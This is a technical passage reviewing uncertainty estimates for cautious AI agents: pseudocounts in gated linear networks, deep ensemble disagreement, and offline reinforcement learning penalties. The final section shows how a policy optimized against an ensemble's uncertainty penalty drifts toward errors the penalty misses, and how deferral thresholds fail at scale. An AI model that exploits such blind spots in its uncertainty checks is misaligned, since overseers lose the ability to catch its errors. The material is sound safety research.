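Here $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N_{\max}$ is the largest of the counts. A neuron with a count of zero has weight 1, and the neuron with the largest count has weight $1/t$. As $t$ grows, the low counts increasingly dominate.

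Take three neurons with counts of 100, 40 and 4 at $t$ = 1,000:

| Count | Weight | Weight × count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.063 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 0.759 | 3.03 |
| Sum | 0.823 | 5.66 |

The pseudocount is 5.66 / 0.823, or about 6.9. The ordinary average would be 48. (A second line of the published formula omits the minus sign, which would turn the soft minimum into a soft maximum of about 99.)

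The algorithm, Gated Linear Contextual Bandits (GLCB), adds an exploration bonus to each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total:

$$\text{estimate} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{\hat N}}$$

In the example, $\ln t$ is also about 6.9, so the square root is about 1.0 and the bonus is roughly $C$. The bonus depends on visits, not on how variable the rewards were, so it reflects only epistemic uncertainty.

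### The bandit results

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a description of the situation, picks one action and observes only that action's reward. Sezener and colleagues compared GLCB with nine other algorithms on seven such tasks. They ran each task for 5,000 steps (3,713 for the smallest dataset) with 500 random seeds.

| Task | Reward | GLCB total | Best rival's total | GLCB rank out of 10 |
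|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | binary | 742 | 676 | 1 |
| census | binary | 2,804 | 2,693 | 1 |
| covertype | binary | 2,825 | 3,002 | 5 |
| statlog | binary | 4,814 | 4,762 | 1 |
| financial | continuous | 3,092 | 3,122 | 2 |
| jester | continuous | 3,216 | 3,269 | 4 |
| wheel | continuous | 4,308 | 4,491 | 2 |

GLCB had the best mean rank, 2.29, against 3.00 for the runner-up, a set of networks trained on different subsets of the data. It was also the only method that never stored or revisited past examples, and it took 5 to 8 milliseconds to choose an action regardless of how much data it had processed.

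GLCB's lead in mean rank depends on one synthetic task, wheel, where the runner-up came eighth. Without wheel, the runner-up would lead with a mean rank of 2.17 to GLCB's 2.33. GLCB also won none of the three tasks with continuous rewards. For these, it splits the reward range into bins and uses a small tree of networks to predict the bin. Sezener and colleagues suspect that such tasks are harder to learn in one pass because they require fine distinctions between action values.

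The theoretical guarantees hold only in the limit. Estimation error goes to zero in every region that keeps recurring, and the agent's average regret goes to zero relative to the best policy the network can represent. The paper calls these results a basic sanity check. It reports no run without the bonus, so it's unclear how much of the performance comes from the counts and how much from the network's fast learning.

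### Continuous outcomes

Budden, Marblestone and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks*, replaced the binary predictions with bell curves. Each neuron receives several Gaussians with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and multiplies them together using gated weights $w_i$. The product is again a Gaussian:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

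With this variant in place of the tree, the bandit algorithm's mean rank on the three continuous tasks improved from 2.67 to 2.0 against the same nine competing algorithms. The Gaussian network had the lowest error on seven of nine standard regression datasets, but on a small dataset about yachts its error was more than three times that of the best method.

The standard deviation that this network outputs cannot replace the pseudocount. The formula for $\sigma$ doesn't contain the means. Two inputs with means 10 and 14, standard deviations 1 and 2, and weights of 1 combine to a standard deviation of 0.89. If the second mean were 100 instead of 14, the result would still be 0.89, even though the means would be much further apart. Training can correct this by lowering the weights until the standard deviation fits the observed errors, but only where there are data.

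### Turning the bonus into a penalty

A cautious agent can use the same quantity with the opposite sign:

$$\text{estimate} - C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{\hat N}}$$

This is a lower confidence bound that uses the pseudocount to measure uncertainty. Sezener and colleagues did not test this bound. Their experiments rewarded agents for seeking out unfamiliar actions, and a score that works well enough for exploration may still fail to prevent harm.

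The pseudocount might rank actions well, but the scale of the penalty needs separate calibration. Grid search set the constant $C$, which scales the penalty, to 0.03 for binary rewards and 0.1 for continuous ones. Suppose action A has an estimated reward of 0.70 and a pseudocount of 6.9, while B has an estimated reward of 0.60 and a pseudocount of 400. With $C$ = 0.03 at step 1,000, the scores are 0.67 and 0.60, so the cautious agent picks A, the less familiar action. It switches to B only if $C$ exceeds about 0.11. If 6.9 were a true count of independent trials with a 50% success rate, the standard error of the estimate would be 0.19, six times A's penalty.

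The sign change also invalidates the convergence proof. In the original algorithm, the bonus of a neglected action grows until the agent tries it again. If the three counts in the earlier example were still 100, 40 and 4 at step 1,000,000, the pseudocount would have fallen to about 4.2 and the square root would have risen from 1.0 to 1.8. Once the agent subtracts this term, an action looks steadily worse the longer it is neglected. An action that no one has ever taken has an infinite penalty. A designer may want this when mistakes are irreversible, but the agent then needs a mentor or recorded examples to learn about anything new.

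### The AI Safety Camp agent

In 2021, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program where volunteers work on short research projects, tried to build a practical version of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, with Cohen as their mentor. To make the agent computable, the team dropped the world-models and used Q-values instead. A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterward.

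Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, but the team's agent keeps a distribution and acts on a quantile below the median. One way to compute such a quantile is from visit counts. If values lie between 0 and 1 and every one of $n$ visits has returned 1, a standard Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior has a 5% quantile of $0.05^{1/(n+1)}$. This is 0.05 before any visits, 0.47 after three and 0.97 after 99. The agent starts out pessimistic about everything and becomes less so only where it has evidence.

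The agent was tested in a finite gridworld with random rewards and movements. Cliffs surrounded the grid, and stepping off one meant zero reward forever. The agent could ask for help from a mentor that acted randomly but safely. It asked less and less often and eventually stopped, earned more reward than the mentor, and never stepped off a cliff.

For continuous environments, where a table of states is impossible, the team planned to approximate the low quantile with gated linear networks. The first goal was to solve cartpole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, without ever dropping the pole. The code is in the repository j-bernardi/pessimistic-agents. AI Safety Camp's account of the project describes the continuous version as ongoing work and gives no cartpole results. The team has therefore demonstrated success only in a world small enough for exact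 counting, where a pseudocount is least needed.

### Far from the data

The bandit experiments drew every situation from one fixed dataset or simulator, so they don't show what happens to the pseudocount after a distribution shift. The predictions that follow are deductions from the geometry of the gates, not measurements.

In one dimension, hyperplanes are thresholds. Suppose a neuron has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has seen 1,000 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. About 159 of them lie above 1, so an input of 1.5 has a count of about 159. An input of 50 has the same count, even though it is far from anything the agent has seen. Adding neurons doesn't fix this, because all inputs above the network's highest threshold share one signature.

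The same happens in higher dimensions. A straight line leaving the data crosses each hyperplane at most once, so the signature stays the same after the last crossing. If some training points lie beyond that crossing, every point farther out in that direction has the same count as they do.

A neuron's regions are usually unbounded, because enclosing a region in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d+1$ hyperplanes. GLCB used eight hyperplanes per neuron on the binary tasks, which had 9 to 389 input features, and two per neuron on the continuous tasks, which had 2 to 32, so every neuron's regions were unbounded. The pseudocount lacks distance awareness, the property that stated uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data.

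The count can also be too high for new combinations of familiar features. Suppose one neuron's gate separates patients who take drug A from those who don't, and another's does the same for drug B. If the records contain 500 patients on each drug and none on both, then for a patient on both, each neuron's count is 500, and so is the soft minimum. Random hyperplanes mix all the features, so real gates would not separate patients this neatly, but the pseudocount can still far exceed the number of times the full signature has occurred.

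The pseudocount should do better when a shift moves the inputs in a new direction, into regions that few training points reached. So it probably detects some unfamiliar inputs, but a low penalty isn't evidence that an input is familiar.

### Forgetting

A visit count never goes down, so it is a fair measure of knowledge only if the network retains what it learned. Ordinary networks often lose old skills when they train on new tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gated linear networks have some protection because inputs from different tasks tend to activate different weight vectors.

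Veness and colleagues tested gated linear networks in 2019 on permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks that each shuffle the pixels of handwritten digit images in a different fixed order. With one pass through each task, the gated network learned and retained more than an ordinary network with elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. The ordinary network did better only when it had ten passes.

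*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting of Gated Linear Networks in Continual Learning* (Munari, Pasa and colleagues, 2022) found that this protection depends heavily on how the data are standardized (centered and rescaled). Munari's master's thesis on the same work, *Extending Gated Linear Networks for Continual Learning* (2022), explains that the random hyperplanes pass close to the origin, so they divide the data properly only if the data are centered there. Badly placed hyperplanes can leave all the data in a single region, and every input would then have the same count.

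An agent that learns online has to estimate the center from the data so far, and the estimate shifts when new tasks arrive. With this kind of standardization, accuracy on the first permuted task fell from 94.5% to 89.5% after seven more tasks. Fixing the standardization in advance with data from all eight tasks removed the forgetting, but a real agent doesn't have data from future tasks.

Even fixed standardization did not prevent forgetting when tasks resembled each other. In split MNIST, where each task is to tell two digits apart, accuracy on the third task, telling 4 from 5, fell from 98.2% to 87.5% after the network learned the last task, to tell 8 from 9. Munari attributes the drop to images from the two tasks falling in the same regions, where learning the later task overwrote the weights.

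This is a problem for uncertainty estimates, though neither work examined them. The images of 8s and 9s that overwrote the weights would also have raised the visit counts of those regions, so the network's pseudocount for 4s and 5s would have risen while its accuracy on them fell.

Munari replaces the hyperplanes with prototypes, which are stored points, and divides the space into regions according to which prototype is nearest. One version adds a new prototype whenever an input lies too far from all the existing ones. It raised average accuracy from 93.3% to 94.8% on permuted MNIST and from 96.3% to 98.3% on split MNIST, without any standardization. This design might also fix the pseudocount, since a distant input would create a new region with a count of zero instead of being assigned the count of an existing region. This would be worth testing, since the thesis reports only accuracy.

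### The largest tests

The published tests discussed here date from 2017 to 2023, and none is large-scale. The bandit networks had 111 neurons each. One bandit task drew on a census table with 2.5 million rows, but each run used only 5,000. The largest of Budden and colleagues' nine regression datasets has 45,730 rows. They also predicted the seven joint torques of a robot arm from 21 measurements. Their mean squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the best competing method, but training took 2,000 passes through the data. The most elaborate image model used 784 networks, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, and matched the best results of its time in a single pass.

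In *Gated Linear Networks for Continual Learning in a Class-Incremental with Repetition Scenario*, Medici (2023) called earlier tests of forgetting extremely simplified and moved to CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Fixed gates have difficulty separating raw photographs, so Medici first encoded them with ResNet-50, a conventional image network, and found that this made the gated network more effective.

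Larger problems would probably need a similar encoder, since gated linear networks don't learn features. The pseudocount would then measure familiarity in the encoder's features instead of in the original images. If the encoder maps a strange object to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the two will have nearly the same count. Li and colleagues found this weakness in detectors based on feature distance. Fixed gates after the encoder can't restore a distinction that the encoder has discarded.

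## Deep ensembles and what their disagreement measures

A deep ensemble consists of ordinary neural networks, which, unlike gated linear networks, learn features. The method uses disagreement among their predictions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced it in 2017. Designers of cautious agents have since used it to penalize uncertain actions and to check reward models, but its usefulness for these purposes depends on what the disagreement measures.

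### Training and pooling

The members of a deep ensemble usually have the same architecture, training data and training settings. They differ in their random starting weights and in the random order of their training examples. The members can train in parallel because none depends on another. Five members take about five times as much computation as one, both in training and in use.

When the outcome is a number, each member $m$ returns a mean $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The pooled variance has two parts:

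$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

Suppose two networks predict braking distances of 20 and 26 meters, each with a standard deviation of 2 meters. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the means is 9, so the pooled variance is 13, most of which comes from the networks' disagreement. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6 meters.

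When the outcome is a class, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. The uncertainty of the average then splits into the mean entropy of the members and the disagreement $I$, as in the formula for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty given earlier. The disagreement can also be written as an average distance from the members to the pool:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

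KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here are three ensembles of four networks, each predicting whether a pedestrian will step out:

| Members' predictions | Total (bits) | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
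| 0.99, 0.97, 0.74, 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

All three ensembles predict 70%, so a car that slows down when total entropy is high would treat them alike, but one that asks for help when disagreement is high would do so only for the last.

Small ensembles understate disagreement. The expected variance of $M$ independent predictions around their own mean is only $(M-1)/M$ of the true variance, which is half for two members and 80% for five. Multiplying by $M/(M-1)$ corrects this bias, but an estimate from two members is still noisy. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) also warn in *Variance-Gated Ensembles* that the averaged prediction may not resemble any member's prediction, in which case its entropy misrepresents the members' spread. One alternative is to average the KL divergence over all ordered pairs of members, which takes 20 comparisons for five members and 2,450 for fifty.

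### Why networks trained alike can differ

A large network has more weights than its training data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

A model with two weights can show where ensemble members disagree. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has input (1, 0) and outcome 3. Every member learns $w_1 = 3$, but $w_2$ keeps its random starting value because the second feature is zero in the example. At the input (2, 0), all members predict 6. At (1, 1), members whose $w_2$ started at −1, 0.2 and 0.8 predict 2, 3.2 and 3.8. They disagree only on inputs with a nonzero second feature, which the training data lacked.

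Deep networks in an ensemble can also differ because their loss is not convex. Training from different initial weights can therefore lead to different solutions that fit the data about equally well.

### Errors that every member makes

Members can also agree and be wrong. They may all be too small to represent the true pattern, or their shared data may lack the information needed to correct them. This shared error is the third term in the decomposition by Alamri and colleagues, and nobody can compute it from the model alone. With the usual logarithmic loss, the term is $\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the true distribution. If the pedestrian's true chance of stepping out is 99%, it equals 1.12 bits for all three ensembles in the table, including the one whose members agree perfectly.

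However, researchers can estimate the average size of the shared error if they can estimate the best achievable loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* for networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty

A language model's loss is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, the floor $E$. The loss above the floor is reducible. If a model is calibrated, its reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the preceding text but not in the model's prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this quantity.

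Corrections fitted to check the calibration of 45 public models lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. This supports the assumption that the models' predictions are calibrated but doesn't prove it, since a more flexible correction might have lowered the loss further.

Pooling the members' predictions gives a lower loss than the average member has. The researchers call this improvement the spread. It is the part of epistemic uncertainty that disagreement makes visible:

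$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{pool}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction. The researchers mainly pool by averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities. With this pooling, the spread at a given point in a text depends only on the predictions, so an agent could compute it before seeing the next token.

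Three models with 9.7 billion parameters each had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte of text (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and a pooled loss of 0.435. Multiplying the difference by 3/2 to correct for the small ensemble gives 0.016 for the part of the epistemic uncertainty that is visible as disagreement. If the floor is 0.334, the total epistemic uncertainty is 0.113, so disagreement shows about 14% of it.

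### How disagreement changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 such comparisons with public models, and others with small models they trained to predict text one byte at a time. The largest public pair was DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, with 671 billion parameters each. The researchers tested the models on web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the test text was in the training data.

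Within each model family, the visible part fell approximately as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the invisible part as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in each ensemble member.

| Family | Members | Sizes fitted | Visible $\gamma$ | Invisible $\alpha$ | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8–10 seeds | 70M–405M | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
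| DataDecide, C4 data | 3 seeds | 76M–1.3B | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 3 seeds | 191M–1.3B | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 2 generations | 0.5B–15B | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 3 seeds | 447M–9.7B | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Byte-level models | 2–3 seeds | 0.9M–170M | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

Seeds are training runs that differ only in their random choices. The ranges in the last column reflect only uncertainty about the floor. Pythia's visible exponent is 0.138 if the fit includes two smaller sizes, so the exponents are somewhat sensitive to the choice of models. The Qwen models also differ in training data and method, so that pair is not a deep ensemble in the usual sense.

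In the public families, making the members ten times larger reduces the visible part of the uncertainty by 24% to 37% and the invisible part by 42% to 53%. The visible share therefore grows slowly with size, even though the disagreement itself shrinks. Most of the uncertainty would remain invisible even at a trillion parameters, though that projection extends far beyond the sizes fitted.

An agent that used ensemble disagreement as a direct measure of its ignorance would underestimate that ignorance by a factor of several. The factor also changes with ensemble size, so a threshold fitted to a small ensemble will be wrong for a larger one.

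In the byte-level models, the spread changed little once training data exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. In the public models, it fell sharply over the first few words of context and only slightly after that. As models grew, the spread fell fastest on easy tokens and slowest on difficult ones, so difficult tokens made up a growing share of the total. The researchers think this explains why the overall decline with model size is so shallow, but they don't know why it follows a power law.

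### Unfamiliar text

The same study tested the ensembles on chess games, proofs in the computer-checked language Lean, chemical formulas and folk tunes in text notation. The spread was generally higher than on web text, sometimes several times higher, and still fell roughly as a power law with size. A cautious agent would want more disagreement on unfamiliar material, but this result is only weak evidence that ensembles provide it, because the models may have seen similar text in training. The study also did not estimate a loss floor for these domains, so it's unclear whether disagreement rose as much as ignorance did.

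They also tested whether disagreement identifies the individual predictions with the most reducible loss. Since nobody knows the true distribution of the next token, they used a stronger model in its place, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs. At the largest size tested in each of four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in reducible loss, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy. In the byte-level models, entropy did better at every size.

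This test misses any error that the ensemble members share with the reference model. The Qwen reference model comes from the same family as the ensemble, so the 54% obtained with it may be too favorable.

### The loss floor

The visible share depends on the floor $E$, but the measured spread doesn't. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They set the upper end at the lowest loss any tested model achieved on the same text.

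From the smallest to the largest Delphi model, the visible share rises from 9.3% to 14.4% if the floor is 0.334, but only from 7.6% to 8.7% if it is 0.260. If the floor were zero, the share would fall from 4.6% to 3.6%. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between about 0.14 and 0.20, well below the estimated range. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the visible share rises with model size, but how steeply it rises is uncertain.

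### Members that share training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so a designer may train one model partway and then let copies continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this loses. They branched their byte-level models at point $b$ of a training run of total length $T$, and gave each branch the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of spread lost was about

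$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Members that share the first 10% of training lose about 31% of the spread, and members that share half lose about 63%. Branching a pair halfway saves only a quarter of its training computation, so it isn't worthwhile if the purpose is to measure uncertainty. The law can't hold through the end of training, because it predicts that members sharing all of their training lose 86% of the spread, when identical models have none. It also comes from models with at most 170 million parameters and one set of branches per size.

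Different starting weights or different data orders alone seem almost enough to produce the full spread among ensemble members. Members that differed only in starting weights had about 96% of the spread of members that differed in both. Members that shared their starting weights and the first 0.5% of training, then differed only in data order, still had at least 90% of that spread in nearly every case.

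Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) loses much more of the spread. It freezes a trained model and trains small additional matrices, so it can produce several versions of a large language model with little compute. Pairs of adapters branched at 62.5% of the training run had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that continued training all their weights, or roughly a tenth of the spread of independent models. Larger adapters had more spread, but even the largest had less than half that of full branches. The adapters also used different optimizer settings, so their limited size may not be the only cause.

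Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing did not solve the problem. A penalty on similar predictions raised the spread of late branches by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the members worse predictors, which canceled 93% to 106% of the gain. The additional disagreement came mostly from errors that the penalty introduced.

### Disagreement as a product of the training procedure

These measurements are averages over ordinary text. Young proves that disagreement need not track epistemic uncertainty at all, and can be far too large or far too small.

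In the two-weight model above, disagreement at the input (1, 1) comes entirely from the starting value of $w_2$. If the designer draws starting weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, the predictions there have standard deviation $\alpha$. But their standard deviation should be $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true $w_2$ across the problems the designer might face, because the training example gives no information about $w_2$.

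Young proves the general result for linear models that have more weights than training examples and noiseless data. For a new input $x$, let $Px$ be the part of $x$ that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. Then

$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\|Px\|^2, \qquad \text{correct variance} = \tau^2\|Px\|^2$$

The ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$ it is 100 times too small. Designers usually choose $\alpha$ to make training work well, without considering $\tau$. In Young's experiments with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples, the variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

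The factor is the same for every input, so in this setting the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly and only the scale is wrong. Held-out data can reveal the right scale only if they vary in directions that the training data lacked. If $x_2$ is zero in every recorded case, the members agree on all of them, whatever $\alpha$ is.

The formula also shows that if $\alpha = \tau$, each trained member of the linear model is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. More generally, according to work by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer that Young cites, members become posterior samples if they start from draws from the prior and training is anchored, which keeps each member tied to its own draw. Ordinary deep ensembles meet neither condition.

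Other training choices also affect the spread. *JUCAL* lists batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout, and whether members train on the full dataset or on random resamples of it. It corrects for them by fitting two constants on held-out data. One rescales the confidence of every member, and the other stretches or shrinks the members' logits around their average. For example, doubling each logit's distance from the average turns predictions of 0.90 and 0.50 into 0.96 and 0.25, which lowers the pooled prediction from 0.70 to 0.61. The same doubling has no effect on two members that both predict 0.70.

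On six text-classification tasks, this method reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. Five members calibrated this way could outperform fifty that shared a single correction. As with any calibration, the constants may become inaccurate after a distribution shift.

### Agreement on a hedge

Disagreement can also fall to zero while the agent remains ignorant. Young adds noise to the earlier world with two regions and a hidden coin, so that labels in region 1 match the coin 90% of the time. The true probability of a label of 1 in region 1 is then either 10% or 90%, and an agent with data only from region 0 can't tell which. The correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats.

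Now suppose we train several networks to minimize their average loss over many simulated versions of this world. The best single prediction is 50%, and every network converges to it. In Young's experiment, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. In an ensemble of true posterior samples, about half the members would predict 10% and the others 90%.

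The networks' prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated across worlds, so calibration tests don't detect the problem and recalibration can't correct it. The theorem assumes that training finds a unique best predictor. This fits networks that learn from many tasks how to draw conclusions from the data they are given, and language models partly do something similar.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measure of invisible uncertainty excludes this ignorance. It counts only what the model misses in the context, and here the context doesn't reveal the coin. The hedged prediction already has the lowest achievable loss, so their method would assign all the remaining uncertainty to the floor. A growing visible share therefore isn't evidence that larger ensembles would detect this kind of ignorance.

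### Uncertainty collapse

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reported that disagreement shrinks as networks get larger, and called this epistemic uncertainty collapse. Kirsch's possible explanation is that a large network acts like an ensemble itself, and averages vary less than the predictions they average. For example, if individual networks' predictions for some input vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.20, averages of 25 networks have a standard deviation of 0.04. An agent that asks for help when the standard deviation exceeds 0.10 would ask if it compared individual networks but not if it compared the averages, even though any error that all the networks share is the same size in both cases.

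Kirsch demonstrated the collapse in explicit ensembles of ensembles. The hypothesis is that a single large network behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it.

Larger models also make smaller errors, so shrinking disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. In the language models, the errors shrank faster than the disagreement. But if a designer moves to a larger model and keeps the old threshold, the agent will ask for help less often, whether or not its errors have fallen enough to justify this.

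### One larger model instead

There is an older dispute about whether ensembles are worth the computation. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested ten ensembles of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on images from shifted datasets than on ordinary test images, but each member was also less certain on the shifted images. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, the researchers found that disagreement was nearly identical on shifted and ordinary images. For an agent that already had this average, disagreement would have added almost no information about whether an image was off-distribution.

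They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score, and the images on which the ensemble improved on a single small network tended to be the ones on which the wider network did too. The variance among the members' predictions equals the amount by which pooling them improves the Brier score, so high variance mostly marked images that a larger model would handle better. The shifted datasets contained the same classes as the originals, in new photographs or with effects such as blur and fog, so the results provide little evidence about inputs of a completely new kind.

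*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* later proved a version of this for random-feature regression, a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. If each member has more features than training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and the predictions of finite ensembles quickly approach those of a single model with the same total number of parameters. The variance among members measures the expected effect of adding capacity, not uncertainty in any usual sense. The result is exact without regularization and approximate with a little of it.

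For language models, by contrast, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that ensembles eventually outperform single models on the same budget, because the benefit of ensembling shrinks more slowly with size than the benefit of using a larger model. The predicted crossover is very uncertain. For a two-model ensemble, it ranges from 20 billion to 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member, depending on the model family, the type of budget and the floor.

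Most of the ensembles measured on ordinary text had a higher loss than the larger model. One pair of 371-million-parameter models had a lower loss than a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data, but only matched a 598-million-parameter model that used the same computation to train on more data. On chess, proofs and the other specialized texts, where members disagreed more, many ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model.

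The two studies also differ on whether disagreement adds information. Abe and colleagues found that it added almost none for mildly shifted images. The other study found that, in the larger public language models, disagreement predicted reducible loss better than a single model's entropy did. Neither study settles whether disagreement adds information far from the training data. A larger model that predicts as well as an ensemble still returns only one distribution. In the pedestrian example, its output would be 70%, and an agent could not tell from that which row of the table it was in.

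## Policies trained against ensemble disagreement

An ensemble's disagreement can be informative on average and still mislead an agent that optimizes against it. Researchers usually test an uncertainty estimate on fixed inputs, but a policy in training moves toward whichever actions score highest. An action can score highest because it is good or because the estimate is wrong in its favor. The policy therefore shifts the distribution toward errors that the uncertainty penalty misses.

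Suppose three networks estimate the values of three actions:

| Action | True value | Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 9.0, 5.0, 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| C | 1 | 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

An agent using only the first network would choose B. An agent using either pessimistic rule would reject B, because the other two networks don't make the same error. But it would choose C, the worst action, because all three networks overrate C by about 7. A heavier penalty on disagreement would only increase C's lead over A.

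Errors like the one on C can be too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If one action in 1,000 has such an error, a test of ten random actions has about a 1% chance of including one. An optimizer that compares 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of encountering at least one, and with 5,000 actions the chance rises to 99%.

### Penalties inside a learned simulator

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't discover such an error by trying the action. One approach is to learn a simulator from the recorded data and train the policy inside it, with a penalty wherever the simulator may be wrong.

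Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train several networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. Short simulated runs start from recorded states, and the policy learns from the penalized reward $\hat r - \lambda u$ described earlier. Their theory requires $u$ to be at least as large as the simulator's error for every state and action. The return in the penalized simulator is then a lower bound on the real return of any policy, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

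$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi\,\bigl[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $\eta$ is the real expected return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty that policy $\pi$ accumulates in the simulator. If the policy that collected the data earns 50 and has $\lambda\epsilon_u = 3$, the learned policy earns at least 44. If some other policy would earn 80 with $\lambda\epsilon_u = 10$, the guaranteed minimum rises to 60.

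Nobody knows how to compute such a $u$ for a neural network, and a single action like C, with a large error and a small $u$, breaks the guarantee. In practice, MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This penalty also doesn't measure disagreement between the networks. If two networks predict speeds of 20 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 2, the penalty is 2 even though their predictions differ by 40. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only this measure, and later researchers put other ensemble measures into the same algorithm.

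*MOReL* (2020) does use disagreement. It computes the largest distance between any two networks' predictions,

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

which is 40 in the example with the two speeds. If this exceeds a threshold, the algorithm treats the situation as unknown and ends the simulated run. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over this cutoff, because the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

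MOPO's penalty, though crude, improved results on 11 of 12 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, compared with the same algorithm without a penalty. In another test, MOPO had to learn to make a four-legged "ant" run at a 30-degree angle from recorded data of it running straight ahead. It scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 for the version without a penalty.

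### The minimum of many value networks

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, do without a simulator. Their algorithm, SAC-N, trains $N$ networks to estimate Q-values and uses the lowest estimate. Each network learns to predict the target

$$y = r + \gamma\Bigl(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a') - \beta\log\pi(a'|s')\Bigr)$$

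where $s'$ is the next recorded state, $a'$ is the action the policy would take there, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards, and the last term encourages varied actions. The policy learns to choose actions with a high minimum.

The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound. If the estimates are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected minimum is about $m - c_N\sigma$, where

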